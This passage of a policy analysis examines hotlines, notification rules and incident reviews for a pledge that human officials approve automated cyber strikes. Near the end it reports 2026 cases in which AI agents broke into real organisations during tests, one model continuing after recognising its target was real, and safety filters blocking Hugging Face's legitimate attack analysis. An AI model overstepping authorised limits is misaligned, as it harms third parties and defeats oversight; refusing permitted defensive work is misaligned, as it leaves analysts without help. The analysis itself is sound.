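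The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and at first carried typed messages. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why the aircraft were flying, so that they would not mistake the flights for the United States joining the Arab-Israeli war.

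Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a US-Chinese military hotline to keep automated cyber exchanges from escalating, according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A country could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. For the approval pledge, A would also need to be able to say that the operation was its own and a listed official approved it, or that the operation was not its own.

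### One exchange, minute by minute

Suppose B did not attack A's grid, but B's embassy in C runs a visa system on the server that A disabled at 02:32. B has also made the approval pledge, so its software can propose a response but not launch one. The times are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:32 | A's tool disables the server in C, and B's visa system goes down with it. |
| 02:33 | B's software finds traces of a tool that A has used before. It proposes disabling a server in A and sends the file to B's official. |
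| 02:36 | B's duty officer messages A with the server's address and the time it failed, and asks whether A did it, whether a listed official approved it and whether more is coming. |
| 02:38 | A's duty officer confirms receipt, promises an answer by 02:50 and holds any further operation against that server. |
| 02:46 | A replies that someone was using the server to attack its grid, that an official approved the strike at 02:31 and that nothing more is planned there. It attaches the receipt for the sealed record. |
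| 02:49 | B confirms with the depositary that the receipt is genuine and earlier than the failure. |
| 02:52 | B's official rejects the proposed response, and B asks A to help restore the visa system. |

A can answer all three questions without revealing how it traced the attack, which flaw its tool exploited or who signed. The receipt proves only that A deposited some record at 02:31, so a suspicious B could ask A to open the part that names the target. Written messages suit this exchange better than a phone call because they are easier to translate and A and B can sign them with keys exchanged beforehand, which protects against an impostor with a cloned voice.

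By asking, B also reveals that it was using the server and that it noticed the failure within four minutes. If B had been running a spying operation there instead of a visa system, its duty officer would probably have stayed silent.

A could have called B before the strike, at 02:14, while A's official was still reading the file. B would have mentioned the visa system, and A's official might have asked the hosting company to act instead. But if B had been the attacker, the call would have warned it to move to another server. It is safer for A to notify B at the moment of launch, saying which server it is disabling and why. The warning is then of little use to an attacker, but it still arrives before B's official has opened a file. However, A can no longer deny the strike once it has sent the notice.

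### What the pause gains

B's official took 20 minutes from the strike to the decision. If both sides' software had been free to act, and each response had taken five seconds, there would have been time for:

(20 × 60) / 5 = 240 responses

About 48 of them would have come before B's duty officer sent the first message. A real exchange would probably end sooner, because each side would run out of computers it already knew how to break into, but the first few responses could disable a hospital.

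One pause can stop a runaway exchange. If A's software only reacts to attacks, it has nothing to react to while B waits for human approval. B's pledge therefore protects B from such an exchange even if A lets its software strike without approval.

The hotline conflicts with the earlier advice to make approval fast. Had B's official approved the response after two minutes, B would have struck at 02:35, a minute before asking its question. B could tell its officials to wait for A's answer or for 20 minutes, whichever comes first, unless the attack is still doing damage. Even then, an official would still have to approve the response. In this example, waiting would do B little further harm because the visa system is already down.

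### Warnings sent and calls ignored

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three links for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency response teams would share technical information. A secure phone line would connect the White House's cyber coordinator to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. Formal questions and notices would go through the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 agreement and already exchanged arms control notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, says the short, set formats these centres use are helpful because they force governments to think through technical and procedural questions. A and B would have to do the same before agreeing on the three questions in the exchange above.

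The best-known cyber message sent through the centres was the Obama administration's warning to Russia on 31 October 2016 about interfering in the US presidential election. It was sent eight days before the vote and more than three months after WikiLeaks published emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee. Russia denied involvement. American officials later said they had seen no tampering with the vote count, but leaks of stolen emails continued, and nobody can show what the message changed. Because it was a formal warning about a slow operation, it is weak evidence of how the line would perform in a crisis lasting minutes.

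The two governments still disagree about that correspondence. In December 2019 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had offered to publish it and Washington had refused. A and B could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing in advance on when either may publish a message.

The United States and China made a different arrangement in September 2015. Each promised timely responses when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and they agreed to set up a hotline for raising problems with such requests. The arrangement was part of a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, where an answer within days may be good enough. Neither side is known to have used it to halt a fast exchange.

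Calls on several other lines have been refused or gone unanswered. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to its defence minister. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls in April 2023.

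Governments seem to treat answering a hotline as a favour they can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when the other side most needs to get through. A duty officer may also be afraid to speak without instructions from the top. A and B could reduce that fear by giving their duty officers standing authority to choose from a few agreed answers, including "received, still checking". They can do little about a government that chooses not to answer, except agree that silence is not in itself proof of guilt and that the caller is then free to decide without an answer.

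### The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents

The newest hotline between rivals is still mostly a proposal. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that US officials there proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides held their first AI talks under their existing mechanism for trade consultations. This is probably why the treasury secretary has made most of the public statements about the dialogue.

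Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are very short. The White House says the countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The Chinese version is almost identical but uses the term AI. Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

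ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter more for the approval pledge because military units carry out many cyber operations, but China's statement gave few details.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public answer on who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria,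 one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the planned channel in a speech on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. This is more a duty to warn about accidents than a right to ask questions. The channel would suit a case in which an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network. It might not cover a deliberate strike by a military unit or an attack by a simple script with no AI, though either could break an approval pledge.

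| Left open in September 2026 | What A and B would need |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Any disruption of a computer the caller owns or uses, with or without AI |
| Who starts the exchange | The victim as well as the state responsible |
| Who answers | A duty officer who can reach the approving officials at any hour |
| How fast | A receipt within minutes and a first answer within about 20 |
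| What happens meanwhile | A short hold on further operations against the named computer |

The hold has to be short and narrow. Otherwise B could attack A's grid and then send a question every hour to keep A from responding.

Al-Sayed also points out that the nuclear centres worked because governments reported on their own missiles, whereas companies develop the most advanced AI and may know about a break-in before their government does. For example, OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If Australia had asked Washington about the intrusion within minutes, an American official might have sincerely denied any involvement. This is less of a problem for the approval pledge, because A's own officials approve its strikes, but A would still need a quick way to question its contractors.

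Lonergan adds that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and should be judged as a confidence-building measure. China has continued to support it in general terms. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that China was willing to keep up exchanges through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

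Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Bessent announced a further understanding, a shared view that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

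That is broader than the leaders' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it falls well short of an approval pledge, because disabling a rented server is hardly a major operation and a human can be involved without approving anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution had proposed a more precise rule, that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different amounts of autonomy.

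As of early December, neither government appears to have published results from a separate November session of the AI dialogue or announced that the incident channel is working. The Shenzhen meeting may have taken the session's place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Can B believe the answer?

Suppose A simply replies that it had nothing to do with the server. B's evidence had suggested a 70 per cent chance that A was responsible. An innocent A would always deny it, and a guilty A might do so 80 per cent of the time. After the denial, the chance that A was responsible is:

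(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.65

The denial has barely changed B's mind, because A loses so little by lying.

A could also use a call to deceive B, asking it to wait for an investigation while A attacks more of B's computers. B can protect itself by asking for something it can observe, such as a halt to the attack. B can't immediately check whether A's software malfunctioned, but it will see within seconds if another server fails after A claims to have stopped. B can also keep blocking traffic and isolating its own systems during the call.

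A may also be reluctant to tell the truth, because saying "our software did it without approval" would be admitting a breach of the model clause. A's duty officer will be tempted to say that the matter is still under investigation, which could remain true for months. B could insist that this reply counts as no answer after 24 hours.

India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 illustrates the dilemma. India waited two days before publicly blaming a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, rejected the explanation as too simple and demanded a joint inquiry. In August India dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Admitting the accident brought India blame, but the delay and the changing explanation gave Pakistan more to complain about. The missile killed nobody and Pakistan did not retaliate, so the case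 doesn't show what would happen after a more harmful accident.

A could limit the damage by quickly answering, for example, "ours, not approved, now stopped" and leaving the cause to an incident review. To encourage this, B and other states could agree to treat a first breach more leniently if A admits it within an hour and repairs the harm. They should not treat a second breach the same way, because that would reopen the malfunction loophole that the model clause closes.

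The best reply to the problem of cheap denials is to keep them. An answer over the hotline is much more specific than a speech, since it concerns one server at one minute. If both governments keep signed copies, a later leak, a server log or a sealed record could prove an answer false. Suppose the risk of exposure made a guilty A deny responsibility only 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise admit it or say nothing. The same denial would then lower B's estimate from 70 to 41 per cent:

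(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.41

This has some historical support. In 1962 the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov, who carried private messages between the Kremlin and the Kennedys, assured them that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba. Aerial photographs soon showed otherwise, and Bolshakov was no longer useful as a go-between. But the Kennedys kept dealing with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who had given the same assurance, apparently without knowing it was false. They needed someone to talk to, which limited the harm the lie did to Moscow.

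A record of past answers should do more to discourage routine lies than to discourage a single lie at a decisive moment, because a government could answer truthfully about minor incidents for years and then use the trust it had earned to lie about one important strike.

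## Incident reviews

After the hotline call, State C has only State A's word that an official approved the strike on the server. In an incident review, other people check that claim against evidence, usually weeks or months later.

### From complaint to consequence

The procedure below is a proposal. Its deadlines are illustrative, though the 30 days for A's answer match the rule suggested earlier.

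| Stage | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | C names the server, the time it failed and its reasons for suspecting A | 14 days after C notices |
| Preservation | C copies the server and its logs; A stops deleting records | At once |
| Questions | Reviewers ask A whether it disabled the server, who approved this and when | 30 days |
| Examination | Reviewers test both sides' records and interview the official | 90 days |
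| Finding | Approved, not approved or undetermined | Six months |
| Consequence | A repairs the harm and corrects its procedure, or other states treat the pledge as broken | Set in the finding |

C has to supply some evidence with its complaint, which makes it harder for B to flood A with false ones.

C can easily ruin its own case, because the hosting company wants its customers back online and restoring the server from a backup may overwrite the traces. Investigators should copy everything first and deposit a hash of the copy with the depositary that holds A's hashes. C could then show that it had not edited the copied logs since the deposit, though it might have edited them earlier. A has to keep staff rosters and messages from that night as well as the sealed record.

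Checking the sealed record takes minutes, but it is harder to tell whether the official really made the decision. Reviewers can compare the approval with the duty roster and the building's entry log, then interview the official without a superior in the room. If someone signed the file at a terminal in a building the official had already left, the approval is probably false. The official should also be able to explain why the hosting company couldn't have acted instead, although a vague memory months later proves little.

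A genuine signature doesn't always clear A, because the model clause also requires the official to carry out a review. If the record shows that the official had a forty-page file open for only eleven seconds, reviewers could still find a breach.

### Who has to prove what

As under the 30-day rule, C should have to prove that A carried out the strike, and A should then have to prove that a human approved it. This puts each burden on the state better placed to find the evidence. C should go first because A can't produce an approval for a strike it didn't carry out.

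A small error rate at the first stage, attribution, can therefore lead to a much larger error rate in the breaches reviewers find. Suppose reviewers attribute ten strikes to A and are wrong about one, because B framed A for it. Officials approved eight of the nine real strikes, so A can produce eight approvals and the reviewers find two breaches. One of those is the strike A never made, which means the reviewers were wrong about 10 per cent of the attributions but half of the breaches. Whenever A has no record of approval to show, reviewers should retest the attribution before announcing a breach.

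The International Court of Justice has dealt with similar problems. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and Britain could not show who had laid them. Because Albania controlled the area, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, but it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. It ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines. Britain refused to hand over some naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events already showed.

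A could try the same excuse, so the pledge should specify in advance what others may infer from a refusal. Say reviewers are sure that A struck the server and see a 30 per cent chance that nobody approved it. A state hiding a breach would refuse to open its records 90 per cent of the time, and an honest state with real secrets 40 per cent of the time. After a refusal, the chance of a breach is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

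That is too weak to justify a finding. But an honest state has much less reason to refuse if A can open only the parts of the record that give the approver, time and target. If an honest state would refuse only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a breach to 89 per cent. Reviewers should therefore ask only for what they need, because a refusal is then stronger evidence of a breach.

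### A private meeting of two navies

The best-tested and most discreet design for incident reviews comes from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. During the 1960s, their warships and aircraft often harassed each other at close quarters, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea while making passes near an American aircraft carrier. The agreement banned simulated attacks and set rules for manoeuvring near the other side's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the navies passed information about incidents through their attachés in each capital and met every year to review how the agreement was working.

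Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the US-Soviet agreement. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident between them. US-Soviet relations were also improving generally, so the agreement can't fully explain these results.

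The yearly meetings also continued when relations were bad. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that in April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeated violations around the landing ship USS Harlan County. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the next review. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed some of its own procedures after Soviet complaints.

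Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) write in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* that senior naval officers run the meetings and leave political disputes alone, but that publicity makes it harder to handle incidents discreetly. In June 2021 a British destroyer sailed near Crimea with journalists on board, and its confrontation with Russian ships and aircraft became news before the two navies could discuss it privately. At the time of writing, the United States and Russia had last held their own consultation in May 2021.

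A and B could use a yearly meeting to discuss recurring faults, such as approvals that had expired before the strike. But such meetings are easier for naval officers, because both crews saw whose ship was there, whereas B's officers might refuse to admit that B had been using the server in C. C, whose server failed, would not attend, and a private finding would do little to A's reputation. In arguing against a similar naval agreement with China, Pedrozo notes that fishing boats and civilian agencies did most of the harassing, and a navy-to-navy agreement doesn't cover them. A meeting of military cyber units could likewise fail to cover A's contractors.

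A later US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities covered something closer to cyber operations, interference with command and control networks. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes the clause. Under it, a side that detects harmful interference may tell the other, which must act quickly to end the interference if its own activities are the cause. A could accept the same duty for its software.

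### An agreement for autonomous systems

Some researchers want to extend the naval model to military AI. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" and cited the 1972 agreement as a precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes this as a forum where states would share information about deploying military machine-learning systems, to make accidents less likely to escalate. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right, because the technology is usable but states can still shape it.

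Little preparatory work has been done. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the idea, and a workshop that followed. One participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

For the approval pledge, the forum would have to ask whether a person or software made the decision, which the navies never needed to ask. It would have to cover simple scripts as well as machine learning.

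### A national board

A domestic board could see files that A would never show foreigners. The United States tried something similar with its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts loosely modelled on the agency that investigates air crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. The board published three reports: on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j in 2022, on the hacking group Lapsus$ in 2023, and on a China-linked intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2024.

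The Microsoft report, in which the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, is the most instructive for the pledge. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key. It admitted to the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Persistent reviewers could test A's first explanation of a strike in the same way.

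However, the board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, a Russian espionage campaign that reached several US agencies, but it never published a review of that case. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American phone companies. The US board also examined attacks on Americans, whereas A's board would have to investigate its own government.

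A could do better by establishing its board in statute, giving members fixed terms and letting the board demand documents. It could also borrow from the rules on air crash investigations, which let other countries with a stake in a crash send a representative. C's representative could follow the inquiry without seeing every secret file. The board would also need to hear about strikes. Just Security has proposed that US officials tell several congressional committees whenever an AI cyber operation exceeds its limits.

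### An international body

C would have more reason to trust reviewers whom A does not appoint. Several organisations have proposed a permanent body to identify who is behind major cyberattacks. In 2016 Microsoft suggested one modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in 2017 the research organisation RAND proposed a consortium of technical and academic experts that would exclude governments.

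Neither exists, largely because governments want to keep control over accusations. Their best evidence often comes from spying, and American and British legal officials have said that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution. A body without that evidence would have to rely on victims and security companies, many of which work for governments. A body staffed mainly by Western companies would also struggle to win the trust of Russia or China. *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere* (Hitchens and Gallagher, 2018) found that states hesitated to cooperate on incident investigations even after promising to do so, and that voluntary measures typically lacked agreed ways to check compliance or resolve disputes.

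A panel for the approval pledge would have an easier task in one respect, because it would request records from a state that had volunteered to keep them instead of searching for a culprit who wants to stay hidden. A and C also don't need a permanent organisation. Each could choose one member from an agreed list, and those two could choose three more members from neutral states.

| Design | Strength | Weakness | Best use for the pledge |
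|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly military meeting | Officers can speak frankly and fix recurring faults | C is absent and findings stay private | Minor lapses between A and B |
| National board | Access to A's secret files | A's government can weaken or abolish it | A first look at every suspected breach |
| International panel | Independence from A | Needs A's consent to see inside evidence | Serious strikes that A and C dispute |

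### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

The accidental intrusions by AI companies' agents are recent evidence of how soon operators admit responsibility and what can be proved from their logs. OpenAI's later technical report dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

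Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest case, from April. It began looking on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three cases by 24 July. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Another incident, from May, took months to become public. In September, the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken control of a German website.

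OpenAI and Anthropic told the public within about a week of finding out, so 30 days is a generous deadline for a willing state. But if asked in June, Anthropic might have sincerely denied everything. A's denial should therefore count for little until A has searched its own logs.

Those logs are also the main evidence of human intent. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic could check its instructions to the models, which said that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had made that untrue, but the instructions support the company's account that nobody meant to attack a real organisation. The models' written reasoning shows that one recognised its target was real and carried on,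 another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped.

Reviewers of A's strike should ask for the same material. An instruction to disable one named server would show that a person wanted it disabled, though that person might not be a listed official. An instruction to "protect the grid", followed by a strike on a server nobody had mentioned, would suggest that the software chose the target. In either case, someone could also have given an order elsewhere. A model's written reasoning may not reflect the real reasons for its choice.

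The Record also notes that the two companies' first accounts of how the agent got in differed in important ways, so reviewers need logs from both companies. They also need AI models they can use to analyze attacks. Hugging Face found that the safety filters on leading models blocked its analysis of the attack, so it had to use a model it ran itself.

Both AI companies asked METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to do an outside review. Anthropic planned to give it every transcript. OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and said the two reviewers would publish their findings and the terms and scope of their work. A could adopt that practice. However, the companies chose their own reviewers, and C would be unlikely to accept reviewers chosen by A.

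The European Commission has stronger powers. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January.

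Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the law applies. A and C should agree on the scope of a review before they need one, or A could spend months contesting the scope.

### Secrecy, politics and delay

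A will object that a review exposes its secrets. Opening only part of the sealed record answers much of that objection, and reviewers could read anything more sensitive in A's own building and leave their notes there. Secrecy is a harder problem when C's evidence comes from an ally's spies. If the ally won't let reviewers see the evidence, their finding may have to be "undetermined" even when A is guilty.

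Governments may also attack findings they dislike. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the chemical weapons watchdog blamed Syria for a sarin attack, and Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. An approval review is less exposed to such attacks because its central questions are narrow. Anyone with the opened record can recompute the hash and compare the times, whatever they think of the panel. Attribution leaves more room for political judgement, so the panel should publish its reasoning and any dissent on it separately.

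The last objection, that a finding after six months can't stop an exchange that lasts six minutes, is correct. According to an article in War on the Rocks, scenario exercises cast doubt on confidence-building measures in general once a crisis is fully under way. SIPRI suggests sorting naval incidents by urgency and sending the most dangerous to a dedicated channel for immediate action. A and C could likewise use the hotline while strikes continue and the review once they stop.

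The prospect of a review can still reduce the pressure to retaliate in the days after an incident. In October 1904 a Russian fleet in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing fishermen. Many in Britain demanded war. The two governments instead agreed to an international commission of naval officers, which reported in February 1905 that there had been no torpedo boats and that the firing was unjustified. Russia paid compensation. Both governments also wanted to avoid war, so the commission was not the only reason for peace, but it gave British ministers something to offer an angry public besides retaliation.

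Sometimes the evidence becomes available only years later. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Moscow secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them from international investigators. Russia released them about a decade later, and the UN's aviation agency reopened the inquiry and completed it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.
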